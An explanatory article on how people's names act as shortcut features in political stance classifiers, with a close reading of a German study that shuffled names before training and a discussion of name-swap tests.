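# Names of people as shortcut features in stance classifiers, and whether anonymising names helps

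## Stance classifiers and how a person's name becomes a shortcut

Stance detection means working out from a text whether its author, or someone the author quotes, is for or against something. Political scientists use it to track support for candidates and policies, and communication researchers use it to check how evenly newspapers report a dispute. The work is done by a text classifier, a program that gives each text one label from a short fixed list, usually "for", "against" or "neither". A modern classifier learns its rules from examples that people have labelled, and it picks up some patterns that those people never had in mind.

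Politicians' names are a common example of a *shortcut feature*, which predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when circumstances change. If a minister almost always appears in the training examples alongside support for a policy, the classifier can come to treat the minister's name as a sign of support, regardless of the rest of the sentence. An obvious remedy is *name anonymisation*, which means replacing or removing names before the text reaches the classifier. Whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks depends on how often the facts about the people named change and on what the label is meant to record.

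### Stance and target

A *stance* is the position a text expresses towards a person, policy or claim, called the *target*. The position can be for, against or neither, and it depends on the target as well as the text. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) gives the example of a tweet insisting that pregnant women are more than "walking incubators" and have rights too. The tweet is "for" if the target is the legalisation of abortion, but "against" if the target is the "pro-life movement".

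Tone is not a reliable guide to stance either. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supportive in stance. A text can also convey a stance on a target it does not mention. Mohammad and his co-authors cite a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in the Republican line-up. A reader who knows that Bush was running against Donald Trump will infer that the tweeter is probably against Trump. The name is legitimate evidence here, because the reader could not make this inference without it.

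### Training and scoring

*Training* is the stage at which a classifier derives its rules from labelled examples. A researcher feeds in, say, 1,000 sentences on arms deliveries, each marked "for" or "against" by a human coder, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the marks as closely as possible. *Fine-tuning* is training that starts from an existing language model. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers first pre-train such a model on very large amounts of unlabelled text, where it learns to predict missing or following words, and then adapt it to a particular task. For example, training BERT, an early model of this kind, further on the 1,000 sentences produces a fine-tuned stance classifier.

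Anonymisation also needs *named entity recognition* (NER), software that finds the names of people, places and organisations in a text. In "Keller flew to Kyiv for Siemens", it should mark Keller as a person, Kyiv as a place and Siemens as an organisation.

To score a classifier, researchers compare its answers with the coders' labels. *Precision* is the share of its "for" answers that are correct. If it gives 50 such answers and 40 are right, its precision is 0.8. *Recall* is the share of the truly "for" sentences that it finds. If there are 80 and it finds those 40, its recall is 0.5. The F1 score combines the two. Singh's lecture slides, *Natural Language Processing* (2024), give the formula as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to about 0.62 here. *Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Suppose 80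 of 100 sentences are "neither" and a program answers "neither" every time. It is right 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only about 0.30, because its F1 score is 0.89 for "neither" and zero for the other two classes.

### Why training gives weight to a name

The mechanism is easiest to follow in logistic regression, a simple classifier that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use as the way into neural networks. It holds a weight *w* for every word, adds up the weights of the words in a sentence together with a constant *b*, and turns the total *z* into a probability:

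*z* = *b* + Σ *wᵢxᵢ*  and  P("for") = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

In the simplest version *xᵢ* is 1 if word *i* occurs in the sentence and 0 if it does not. A positive weight counts towards "for", a negative one towards "against". Training starts with all weights at zero and goes through the labelled sentences one at a time. After each sentence it changes every weight by

η × (*y* − *ŷ*) × *xᵢ*

where *y* is the correct label (1 for "for", 0 for "against"), *ŷ* is the probability of "for" that the classifier has just computed, and η is a small step size. Nothing in the rule concerns meaning. Any word that lowers the error gains weight, and a name is a word.

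A name gains weight in training in the same way as a word like "support". Suppose a fictional Minister A is named in 100 training sentences, 90 "for" and 10 "against", in a training set that is balanced between the two classes overall. At the start *ŷ* is 0.5, so each "for" sentence raises the weight of the name by half a step and each "against" sentence lowers it by half a step. The weight grows because there are nine times as many "for" sentences. As it grows, the upward steps shrink and the downward steps lengthen, until they cancel out where 90 × (1 − *ŷ*) = 10 × *ŷ*, which is at *ŷ* = 0.9. If the sentences contain nothing else of use, the weight of the name is then about 2.2, the natural logarithm of odds of 9 to 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, and the average of this error on the 100 sentences has fallen from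 0.69 to 0.33.

This happens with real data too. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a logistic regression on sentences from film reviews and looked at the largest weights. "Spielberg" had a strongly positive weight because many of Steven Spielberg's films get good reviews. "Seagal", the surname of an actor known for martial-arts films, had a more negative weight than "failure".

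Wang and Culotta count a word as genuine evidence if, all else being equal, one would expect it to help determine the label. One way to check is to compare nearly identical sentences that differ in that word. In a remark about how seldom one sees such a film, swapping "refreshing" for "rare" flips the label, whereas the label stays the same when "Spielberg" is swapped for "Kevin" after "under the direction of". Their two human annotators agreed on 96% of the words they sorted into genuine and spurious, so people find the distinction fairly easy, but it isn't available to the classifier during training. *UNMASK* (2026) describes spurious patterns as ones that appear consistently across examples without being logically necessary for the task.

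A fine-tuned language model minimises the same kind of error and has far more parameters to store an association between a name and a label, although it has no single weight for each name. It may also have learned such an association in pre-training, if the minister was in the news often enough.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a new sentence names Minister A and also contains a phrase such as "warned against rushing into", which in the training data is four times as common in "against" sentences as in "for" sentences. The name contributes odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "for", and the phrase contributes odds of 4 to 1 in favour of "against". Multiplying 9 by ¼ gives odds of 2.25 to 1 in favour of "for", a probability of 69%, so the classifier answers "for" even though the sentence's wording points to "against". Adding the weights gives 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, which the formula above converts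 to the same 69%.

As long as the minister's habits don't change, "for" is more likely to be right: if the calculation is correct, 69% of such sentences really are "for". Then the minister reverses position, and only 10 in 100 new sentences with the name are "for". The true odds fall to 1/9 × ¼, or 1 to 36. The classifier's weights were fixed at the end of training, so it still computes odds of 2.25 to 1 and answers "for".

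The multiplication is valid only if the name and the phrase are independent given the label, meaning that the phrase is just as frequent with Minister A's name as without it among "for" sentences, and likewise among "against" sentences. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of their textbook, call this the naive Bayes assumption, after the classifier built on it. This assumption rarely holds exactly in real language. For example, Minister A may say "warned against rushing into" only when truly opposed, in which case the phrase should count for much more than 4 to 1 when it appears with this name. Logistic regression fits all its weights jointly and so corrects for some overlap between words. A fine-tuned model can also represent combinations of a name and a phrase, but it would have only ten "against" sentences containing the minister's name from which to learn this one.

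### What the name is worth before and after

When a sentence names Minister A and contains no other cue to stance, a classifier that relies on the name always predicts "for". A classifier trained and tested on masked text, in which a placeholder replaces the name, has no cue on which to base its prediction.

| | Correct before the reversal | Correct after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with names | 90% | 10% |
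| Classifier with masked names | 50% | 50% |

If a share *s* of the texts comes from after the reversal, the classifier with names gets 90 − 80*s* per cent right. When *s* is one half, it gets 50 per cent right, the same as the classifier without names. When *s* is smaller, the classifier with names is more accurate.

The name helps most, though, when sentences contain no other cue. Suppose each sentence also contains wording that indicates the right stance four times out of five. The masked classifier follows the wording and gets 80% in both periods. The classifier with names still predicts "for" every time, because the odds favour "for" by 2.25 to 1 even when the wording suggests "against", so its accuracy stays at 90% before the reversal and 10% after. The two classifiers are now equally accurate when 90 − 80*s* = 80, so the break-even share of new texts drops to one eighth. The stronger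 the cues in the text, the smaller the share of new texts needed for masking to help. A partial reversal raises the break-even share. If 40% of the minister's sentences are still "for" afterwards and there is no other cue, the name remains the better guide until four fifths of the texts are new.

A name can more easily decide a classifier's output when the wording leaves human readers undecided, and such texts are not rare. In Burnham's *Stance Detection* (2023), people coded tweets and congressional newsletters for their stance on Trump. They disagreed on 19.5% of the test documents that mentioned Trump and 34.0% of those that did not. In *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (2021), Joseph, Shugars and colleagues studied tweets on COVID-19 lockdowns, and neither annotator was very confident in 61% of cases. The labels are partly responsible.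 In *Stance Labels Fail When They Matter Most* (2026), Zhang notes that the three-way scheme comes from the analysis of debates, where speakers take sides, and fits badly when someone accepts climate science but opposes a carbon tax. In Zhang's view, it works reasonably well when the target is a single person such as Trump.

The usual way of testing hides this weakness. In a *same-period test*, researchers draw the test data at random from the same collection and period as the training data, so Minister A is "for" in 90% of the test sentences as well. The classifier with names scores 90% and the masked one 50%, so masking looks like a mistake. Wang and Culotta note that removing spurious words need not improve accuracy on a random sample, because the same correlations hold there. They therefore separately scored the sentences in which the cue misleads, such as negative reviews that mention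 Spielberg. A *temporal split*, which means training on earlier texts and testing on later ones, can also reveal the weakness if something relevant changed in between. *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection* (2025) describes the resulting pattern as good performance on familiar data and failure on people or contexts that were not in the training data.

### Two meanings of a stance label

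So far we have treated the coders' labels as the correct answers. But coders can be judging either what the text expresses or what the person believes.

Burnham's definitions show how close a person's stance is to the stance a text expresses. Burnham defines stance as how an individual would answer a proposition, which is a fact about a person. Stance detection is identifying what a text expresses, as a human reader with the relevant context would understand it, and Burnham explicitly excludes using texts about other things to guess someone's view of abortion. In *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish the stance of a message, which is closer to a public statement, from the stance of a user, which is closer to a privately held attitude. They think the field has concentrated on messages largely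 because data about users are hard to get. The labelling instructions of Mohammad and his co-authors mix the two. They asked annotators for the tweeter's own stance, inferred if necessary, but also told them to choose "supports" when the tweet merely echoed somebody else's favourable view.

Joseph and colleagues compared annotators' readings of tweets with survey responses from the same 1,129 people who had posted them. Leaving out neutral responses, around 30% of the users whose tweets were read as pro-mask or pro-vaccine had given the opposite answer in the survey. For tweets read as anti-Trump, the figure was about 25%. The researchers had sampled similar numbers of people from each side, so the mismatch would probably be smaller among ordinary users, most of whom favoured masks. Some people had also changed their minds between survey and tweet, but this cannot fully explain the mismatch,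 because two surveys of the same person agreed more often than a survey and a tweet did at every time gap the researchers examined.

Suppose Minister A has made ninety earlier statements in favour of arms deliveries. Those statements are good evidence of what the minister believes, but they don't establish whether a particular new sentence expresses support. A classifier that labels the new sentence by associating the minister's name with those earlier statements is using a shortcut, even when its label is correct.

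The line is somewhat blurred, because readers use what they know of a speaker to resolve an ambiguous remark. "We must do right by Ukraine" may mean something different from a politician who has demanded tanks for months than it does from a pacifist. Burnham counts such background as legitimate context and shows what can happen without it. Two tweets in a standard dataset praise the Spanish-language broadcaster Univision. Annotators who apparently knew of its quarrel with Trump marked one as against Trump, while others marked the second as neutral. Burnham recommends supervised classifiers for such cases, since they can learn from the training data that support for Univision goes with opposition to Trump. A classifier learns this association in the same way that it learned the weight on Minister A, and the association helps only while the quarrel lasts.

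### How the link between name and stance breaks

The clearest case is a person who changes position, as in the worked example. Joseph and colleagues mention Rick Scott, a US senator for Florida. Retweeting a pro-mask message from Scott early in the pandemic might mean something very different from retweeting him a few months later, after he had begun mixing pro-mask and anti-mask rhetoric. Rieger, Yanchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot learning for automated content analysis*, warn of the same danger for prominent politicians in the news, such as the German foreign minister Annalena Baerbock, whose name coincided with support for arms deliveries in 90% of cases in their data. A classifier trained only on data from before a person changed their mind might consistently misclassify their later statements.

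A new office can break the link between a politician's name and a stance, even if the politician's convictions stay the same. Suppose an opposition politician who attacks every budget becomes finance minister and starts defending them. The same name then appears in texts that cover different topics and take different sides, while the predecessor's name, which used to appear with the government's position, appears in criticism of it. Collections that span a change of government contain many such swaps. In fake-news data, researchers have traced them with local mutual information, a score that is high for words that are frequent and occur mostly with one label.

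The link also breaks when a person is spoken about instead of speaking. "Minister A called for immediate deliveries" is "for", while "The opposition accused Minister A of dragging the country into war" is "against", and both contain the name. Rieger and his co-authors warn that if someone appears in the training data only as a speaker, the name alone will bias the classifier on sentences that refer to that person. Both kinds of sentence can appear in the same newspaper on the same day, so a temporal split may not catch this, but a test set with enough sentences about the person will.

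### Ways to anonymise names

Four methods recur in the experiments. *Name masking* replaces every name with one placeholder, such as [PERSON]. *Consistent placeholders* are masking that keeps people apart within a text, as [PERSON_1] and [PERSON_2]. *Name shuffling* replaces each name with another real name drawn at random from the data. A *role label* keeps the office or occupation, such as "President of the United States", and drops the person. Applied to an invented sentence, they give:

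| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | Anna Keller accused Paul Brandt of blocking the deliveries, and Brandt denied it. |
| Name masking | [PERSON] accused [PERSON] of blocking the deliveries, and [PERSON] denied it. |
| Consistent placeholders | [PERSON_1] accused [PERSON_2] of blocking the deliveries, and [PERSON_2] denied it. |
| Name shuffling | Marta Lenz accused Jonas Weil of blocking the deliveries, and Weil denied it. |
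| Role label | The foreign minister accused the opposition leader of blocking the deliveries, and the opposition leader denied it. |

The methods lose different information. Masking names hides who denied what. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), a paper on evasive answers by politicians, tries consistent placeholders so that a classifier can still match a person in the question with the same person in the answer. Shuffling names keeps the text looking natural. In a balanced training set, Minister A's name then appears in "for" and "against" sentences about equally often, instead of at odds of 9 to 1, so the classifier gives it almost no weight. A role label still works when a new foreign minister takes office, but it can mislead the classifier when foreign policy changes, because the office can become a shortcut just as the name did.

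All four depend on NER, so any name the software misses stays in the text. Masking also keeps the surrounding words, and "Foreign Minister [PERSON]" identifies one person at any given time. When the target is a person, replacing every name hides the target too. If a tweet praises [PERSON] and attacks [PERSON], its stance towards Donald Trump can't be recovered, so anyone anonymising such data has to keep the target's name or give it its own marker.

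## The German debate on arms for Ukraine: replacing names at random before training

The fictional Minister A has a real counterpart in Annalena Baerbock, Germany's foreign minister in 2022. Rieger and colleagues trained classifiers to find statements for and against German arms deliveries to Ukraine. In early trials they noticed systematic errors around the names of certain people, so they tried name shuffling and concluded that it helps. Their figures are too noisy to support that conclusion, but they suggest that shuffling does little harm.

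### The articles and the codes

The researchers started with 26,057 articles from 145 German media outlets that mentioned both Ukraine and weapons and appeared between 1 January and 30 November 2022. A narrower search for sentences about supplying weapons or military support reduced these to 14,697. The researchers then kept only leading daily and weekly titles, which left 7,301 articles from 22 outlets. Two coders checked the narrower search on 200 articles. They found that 79% of the articles it returned were about German arms deliveries, and that it returned 86% of the articles on that subject.

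Four coders then labelled 190 articles sentence by sentence, in three batches. They gave each sentence that took a position on German arms deliveries to Ukraine one of four labels: claim for, claim against, argument for or argument against. A *claim* states a position without a reason, such as "Ukraine needs German weapons now and not later!" An *argument* adds a reason, for instance that heavy weapons could provoke a third world war. They labelled all other sentences "no stance", including reports of what Germany is delivering or could deliver.

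Direct and reported speech are coded the same way, so "X called for immediate arms supplies" gets the same code as a quotation in which X demands them. The label records the position that a sentence attributes to someone, and that person's name often appears next to the position. The target is a policy, not a person, so replacing people's names doesn't hide the target.

The coders found the task hard. Krippendorff's alpha measures their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha for whether a sentence took a position rose from 0.59 in the first batch to 0.81 in the third. Alpha for which of the four codes fitted was 0.50 in the first batch, 0.67 in the second and 0.66 in the third. Rieger and colleagues kept only the 381 of 446 sentences on which most coders agreed about the code. They acknowledge that dropping unclear cases may make the classifiers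 look better than they are. They then added randomly chosen "no stance" sentences until these made up 80% of the data. The development set in the table is used to choose between versions of a classifier during training.

| Code | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for | 46 | 4 | 13 |
| Argument against | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| Claim for | 101 | 13 | 24 |
| Claim against | 81 | 14 | 19 |
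| No stance | 1,091 | 155 | 317 |

All three parts come from the same eleven months, so this is a same-period test.

Some sentences contain two opposed positions, one inside the other. The researchers call these sentences *onion-structured*. In an example from the coders' instructions, "Kira Rudyk is disappointed with the coalition's demands not to supply tanks", the coalition is against supplying tanks and Rudyk, a Ukrainian politician, is for it. Coders had to record the inner position, that of the actor who comments on arms deliveries directly, so this sentence counts as a claim against supplying tanks. The data contain 49 onion-structured sentences, about one in eight of those with a stance.

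The researchers suspected that a classifier could not learn this kind of contradiction from a few examples. They therefore made a second version of the data in which the 49 sentences carry the opposite stance, that of the outer actor. (At one point the article describes the two versions the other way round, but the instructions to coders and the examples in them are clear.)

### Two ways of training the classifier

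Each classifier is a fine-tuned version of XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pre-trained on text in 100 languages. The coders had consulted the two sentences before and after each sentence they coded, so the classifier's input includes this context too. The sentence to classify comes first, then the preceding context, then the following context.

Rieger and colleagues trained the model in two ways. One version trained only on the arms-delivery sentences. The other trained first on 25,209 English sentences about eight other controversial topics, which annotators had labelled as pro, con or no argument, and then on the arms-delivery sentences. In both cases, training passed over the data 50 times, and the researchers kept the model from the pass that scored highest on the development set. That set had only four "argument for" sentences, so the choice of pass must have depended partly on luck. The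 researchers trained each combination five times because random starting values lead to somewhat different classifiers.

### Baerbock and the reasons for removing names

The researchers feared that Baerbock's name, which appeared with support in 90% of cases, would outweigh everything else in the sentence. They concede that stopping a model from learning people's positions may sound fallacious, since human readers also consider who is speaking.

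They replace the names anyway because people change position, and because someone who only speaks in the training data may be talked about in new sentences. Both reasons apply when new data differ from the training data, which is not the case for the test data in the following experiment.

Rieger and colleagues give little evidence of the problem itself. They don't report which other names caused trouble or how many errors they saw. They also don't report how many sentences name Baerbock, so a 90% association could rest on ten sentences or on fifty.

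### How the shuffling works

The procedure begins with ner-german-large, a named entity recogniser from the Flair software library. PromptLayer's catalogue page for the program gives an F1 score of 92.31% on a standard German benchmark, across people, places, organisations and other names. Part of that performance comes from using text from the surrounding document, which raised F1 by 1.15 points on average across languages in *FLERT* (2020), the paper that introduced the program's architecture. If the program misses people's names at about the rate its overall score suggests, roughly one name in thirteen stays in place.

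The researchers then listed all the people the program had found and replaced each occurrence of a name with a random entry from that list. If the same person appeared twice in one sentence, both occurrences got the same replacement.

In one of the paper's sample sentences, Saxony's prime minister, Michael Kretschmer of the conservative CDU, speaks out against heavy weapons. After shuffling, the sentence might begin "Saxony's Prime Minister Andrij Melnyk (CDU)". Melnyk was the Ukrainian ambassador and had been demanding weapons for months, so a name that usually appears in sentences labelled "for" would now appear in one labelled "against".

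The office and the party remain, though, and they identify Kretschmer almost as clearly as his name did. Other sentences name no person, so the procedure leaves them unchanged, including "The strongest demands for arms deliveries come from the CDU" and a sentence about what Kyiv would like. A classifier can still learn that the CDU supports deliveries, and this shortcut would fail in the same way if the party changed its position.

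A single random draw also fails to remove every association between names and labels. If a name lands in three of the stance-bearing training sentences, the chance that all three express the same stance is about one in four, and the classifier goes through the same sentences up to 50 times. Drawing new names at each pass would remove these accidental patterns. The article describes shuffling as a step before training, which suggests that names were drawn only once.

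A random name can also change what a sentence means. The coding rules treat deliveries explicitly from other countries as irrelevant. The British prime minister Boris Johnson appears in the articles, so the procedure could replace the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, with Johnson in a sentence such as "Scholz promised more tanks". A reader would then take the tanks to be British and the right label to be "no stance", but the sentence keeps its original label.

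### One person under several names

The rule about repeated names covers a single sentence, but the classifier's input usually contains five. *Few-shot learning for automated content analysis (FLACA) in the German media debate*, a poster by Rieger, Ruckdeschel and colleagues on the same project, includes a sample input in which the sentence to classify is an appeal not to let up in supporting Ukraine and names nobody. The sentence before it quotes NATO's secretary-general, Jens Stoltenberg, and the one after it mentions that Johnson had expressed a similar view. For inputs like this, shuffling can break the link between name and stance only if it also covers the surrounding sentences.

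If each sentence gets its own random draw, however, someone who appears in three sentences turns into three people. Often this does no harm, because the sentence to classify expresses its stance in its own words. It does harm when the stance depends on who is who, as in this invented passage:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Keller called for tanks. Brandt warned of escalation. The chancellor sided with Brandt. |
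| Shuffled sentence by sentence | Lenz called for tanks. Weil warned of escalation. The chancellor sided with Krug. |
| Shuffled once for the passage | Lenz called for tanks. Weil warned of escalation. The chancellor sided with Weil. |

In the original passage, the last sentence is against deliveries. Replacing names at random separately in each sentence makes that impossible to tell, so the training label "against" becomes noise. Drawing one replacement per person for the whole passage would preserve the connection between mentions of the same person and still hide who the people are. This would require recognising that "Annalena Baerbock" and "Baerbock" are the same person, which named-entity recognition (NER) alone doesn't do.

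Pronouns cause a milder version of the problem. One passage in the researchers' error analysis reports a consensus in the government that arms deliveries were "currently not helpful", and attributes the remark only to "she". Her name appears earlier in the article, and the random replacement may well be a man's name, which would not match the pronoun.

It is also unclear whether Rieger and colleagues replaced the names in the test sentences. They write in one place that they replaced names "before training" and in another that they replaced them throughout "our dataset", which would include the test set. The 2024 journal version also contains both phrases. Their error analysis prints test sentences with the real names, but they may have put these back for readers.

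If the researchers kept the real names in the test sentences, the scores measure how a classifier trained on shuffled names performs on real newspaper text. If they shuffled those names too, the classifiers trained on real and shuffled names were tested on slightly different sentences, and the second classifier's performance on real articles remains unknown. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the analysis scripts, which the researchers share online, to find out which they did.

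### Two gains and two losses

Two training methods and two versions of the onion labels give four comparisons between real and shuffled names. The figures are macro-F1 scores over the five codes, with the standard deviation across five runs.

| Onion labels | Training | Real names | Shuffled names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As coded | Plain | 0.594 ± 0.027 | 0.585 ± 0.040 | −0.009 |
| As coded | With other debates first | 0.634 ± 0.036 | 0.660 ± 0.027 | +0.026 |
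| Swapped | Plain | 0.608 ± 0.067 | 0.566 ± 0.048 | −0.042 |
| Swapped | With other debates first | 0.627 ± 0.039 | 0.635 ± 0.026 | +0.008 |

Rieger and colleagues point out that the best result, 0.660, came with shuffled names. They conclude that shuffling improves results because the model seems to rely more on the argument and less on the person making it. They used shuffled names in all their later experiments, so those experiments include no comparison with real names. The poster describes shuffling as effective but gives no figures.

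The four comparisons don't show an overall improvement. Two scores rise, two fall, and the average change is −0.004. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, falls in three of the four. The changes are also small relative to the variation between runs, so they could easily be due to chance. With five runs on each side, the gain of 0.026 has a standard error of about 0.020, and the loss of 0.042 has one of about 0.037.

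Both gains were in classifiers that had first learned from other debates, while the plain classifiers had both losses. This difference may be real, because a classifier that has already learned from 25,209 sentences how people express support and opposition can rely on the wording when the names stop being useful. The plain version has only 273 stance-bearing sentences to learn from, so it may lose more.

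The F1 score for "claim for" supports the same conclusion. It dropped from 0.689 to 0.597, about three standard errors, in the plain classifier with labels as coded. A bare claim gives no reasons, so the name is one of the few cues available. But this is the most striking of sixteen such comparisons across the four stance codes, and with that many, one will often look striking by chance.

Repeated runs don't measure the uncertainty that comes from the test set, because they all use the same one. It contains 70 sentences with a stance. Of these, 13 are arguments for deliveries, and that code accounts for over two fifths of the gain from 0.634 to 0.660.

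Shuffling names may not have been able to raise the score much in this test. Suppose five of the 70 sentences name Baerbock, and 90% of sentences naming her are "for". On average, her name would then point to the wrong stance in only 0.5 of the five sentences, so correcting every such error would barely change the overall score. Detecting the improvement would require scoring the sentences with misleading names separately, as Wang and Culotta did with film reviews.

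Names should help in a same-period test, so a modest loss from replacing them at random would not have been surprising. The average change was −0.004, which is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.03 to a gain of about 0.02, counting only the variation between runs. There is therefore no sign of a large loss, which is the more useful result for someone who expects politicians to change position.

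### How much of the score concerns stance

Macro-F1 over five codes mixes two tasks, telling "for" from "against" and telling claims from arguments. The second is much harder. In one run, the best classifier made 26 errors on the test set. The most frequent error, which occurred 10 times, was to label an argument as a claim while getting the stance right. The classifier seems to rely on words such as "because" or "therefore", since it tended to predict a claim when they were missing.

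When Rieger and colleagues merged the codes into "for", "against" and "no stance" in their second experiment, macro-F1 reached about 0.90 with the full training data. In the poster, GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, also did better on stance alone, scoring above 0.77 in every run, compared with 0.57 on the five codes without any training examples.

A classifier can therefore match the whole gain from shuffling without changing the stance it assigns to any sentence. For example, a classifier with results similar to the best model's might label 11 sentences "argument for" and correctly find 5 of the 13 real ones, for an F1 score of 0.42. It might label 30 sentences "claim for" and correctly find 18 of the 24 real ones, for an F1 score of 0.67. If it moved two real arguments from "claim for" to "argument for", their stance would stay the same, but the two F1 scores would rise to 0.54 and 0.69.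 Macro-F1 over the five codes would rise by 0.029, which is more than the 0.026 in the table.

Testing whether shuffling names affects stance classification would require comparing three-way scores with real and shuffled names. The researchers computed three-way scores only in the second experiment, where all the names were shuffled. The average was 0.90. If "no stance" scored about 0.98, as it did in the first experiment, "for" and "against" averaged about 0.86, which left some room for improvement. Some of the remaining stance errors may involve names, but the published results don't separate those errors from the rest.

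### What happened with the onion sentences

Swapping the stance of the 49 onion sentences had no clear effect on the overall score either. With real names, macro-F1 rose by 0.014 in the plain classifier and fell by 0.007 in the one first trained on other debates. With shuffled names, it fell by 0.019 and 0.025 respectively. Rieger and colleagues draw no conclusion about which labels work better.

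The F1 score for "claim for" fell in all four comparisons, by between 0.06 and 0.12. That fits the suspicion that contradictions are hard to learn. With the labels as coded, the words "demands not to supply tanks" go with "against", as they would in any other sentence. Swapping the labels pairs those words with "for", and the classifier has to take account of Rudyk's disappointment to predict that label. However, the four comparisons use nearly the same two dozen test sentences, so they are weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

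Onion sentences are also where a name is most likely to mislead a classifier. If Rudyk's name usually appears with "for" elsewhere in the data, a classifier that relies on it will answer "for" here, although the coders' label is "against". Once the labels are swapped, the same shortcut gives the right answer, so swapped labels should do relatively better with real names than with shuffled ones. They do, but the difference is no larger than its standard error.

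Scoring the onion sentences separately, once with real names and once with shuffled names, would come close to testing the warning about people whom others mention. The researchers report no such score. If the 49 onion sentences are spread evenly, only about ten are in the test set.

### A change of position inside the corpus

The warning about changed positions is easier to test, because the German government reversed its position during the period the articles cover. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, it refused to send weapons. In one passage from the error analysis by Rieger and colleagues, Scholz cites a principle of not exporting "lethal weapons" and Baerbock refers to Germany's restrictive export guidelines. The best classifier, trained on shuffled names, identified both the stance and the argument correctly.

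The coders' instructions include a later statement by Scholz, made after a meeting with Johnson, about continuing to provide Ukraine with useful weapons. The statement is coded "claim for", so Scholz's name occurs on both sides of the question within one year.

Scholz called the change a *Zeitenwende*, or turning point. *Ukrainian ambassador* (2025), a European Pravda interview, explains the word as a fundamental shift in Germany's view of the world and its policy on Ukraine, Russia and arms supplies. The change in Baerbock's party, the Greens, was deep enough that Sturm (2025) devoted a thesis, *Transformation der grünen Rüstungspolitik*, to the party's ideological shift on armaments. The 90% figure for Baerbock is an average over the dataset, and the figure for January and February may have been much lower than the one for the summer.

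Rieger and colleagues did not split their data by date. Training on articles from before the invasion and testing on later ones would have shown whether real names bias a classifier towards the government's old position, and whether shuffling them prevents this. Researchers have made similar comparisons with fake-news data from different years. The test would be demanding here because the arguments changed along with the positions, so a classifier could fail on the new vocabulary however the names were treated. Comparing real and shuffled names on the same later articles would help to separate the two effects.

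The group has since coded far more sentences. *PETapter* (Rieger, Ruckdeschel and Wiedemann, 2024) uses 1,766 sentences with a stance from the same debate, about 1,000 of them for testing. The group drew articles first and then sentences, so that closely related sentences from the same article would not end up in both the training and test data, which could inflate the scores.

For a classifier that gets 90% of stances right, the standard error of that percentage is about 3.6 points with 70 test sentences and just under 1 point with 1,000. The larger test set could therefore show a difference of a few points in stance accuracy, and with the articles' publication dates it could also be split into sentences from before and after the invasion. However, *PETapter* is about a more efficient way of fine-tuning and does not compare real names with shuffled ones. ("Shuffle" in its results refers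 to deliberately mismatched label words.)

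## Swapping names in the input of trained stance models

In a *swap test*, the researcher changes only the name in each sentence given to a single trained classifier and counts how often the prediction changes. Any change must come from the name. By contrast, a classifier trained on real names and one trained on shuffled names differ partly by chance, because they come from separate training runs. A swap test also needs no labels, so researchers can run it on thousands of uncoded sentences.

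A swap test measures how much a classifier's predictions depend on names, not their accuracy. A classifier that always answers "for" gets a perfect score on this test because swapping names never changes its prediction.

### When the prediction should change

Whether a changed prediction is an error depends on what the name does in the sentence. These invented cases all replace Keller with Brandt:

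| Text | Target | Where the name changes | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller called for more tanks. | Arms deliveries | Text | Same stance |
| Keller is the only sane candidate. | Keller | Text only | Different stance |
| Keller is the only sane candidate. | Keller | Text and target | Same stance |
| I agree with Keller about the tanks. | Arms deliveries | Text | Depends on Brandt's views |

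In the first row the name is incidental, so a changed prediction is an error. In the second, the text now praises Brandt instead of Keller, so a classifier that still predicts "for" is not using the name. The last row can't be labelled without outside knowledge. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, give a starker example, in which "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different sentiment scores. They accept that some swaps will wrongly count against the model and rely on averages over many sentences.

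### Names matter most when the wording is weak

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested one model that scores a comment's toxicity and another that scores its sentiment. They took 1,000 comments from each of four online collections and replaced a "he" or "she" in each with the names of controversial public figures. Because they started from pronouns, no particular set of names influenced which comments they chose. The gap between a comment's highest and lowest scores averaged at least 0.10 on the toxicity scale (0 to 1) and between 0.36 and 0.42 on the sentiment scale (−1 to 1).

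They also compared the comments labelled toxic when they contained the pronoun with those labelled toxic when they contained a name. They used the Jaccard distance, which is the share of comments in either group that are in only one of them. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.40, depending on the score at which a comment counts as toxic. They conclude that roughly 10–40% of toxic labels could flip, which is somewhat too high. If each group has 100 comments and 80 are in both, 20% of the original toxic comments lose their label, but 40 of the 120 comments are in only one group, so the distance is 0.33.

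Names changed the toxicity score less in comments that were already toxic (a correlation of −0.48). This may be partly because a score close to 1 has little room to rise. But Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024), in *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, found a similar pattern in a Polish sentiment model whose scores were not limited in this way. They put the names of 24 politicians into the same sentences. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between politicians was 4.35 points in neutral sentences and 1.29 in political ones, which contained words such as "support" or "against". Both results fit the earlier arithmetic, in which a name decides the prediction when the rest of the text provides little evidence. A swap test that used only sentences with a plainly expressed stance would therefore underestimate the effect of names.

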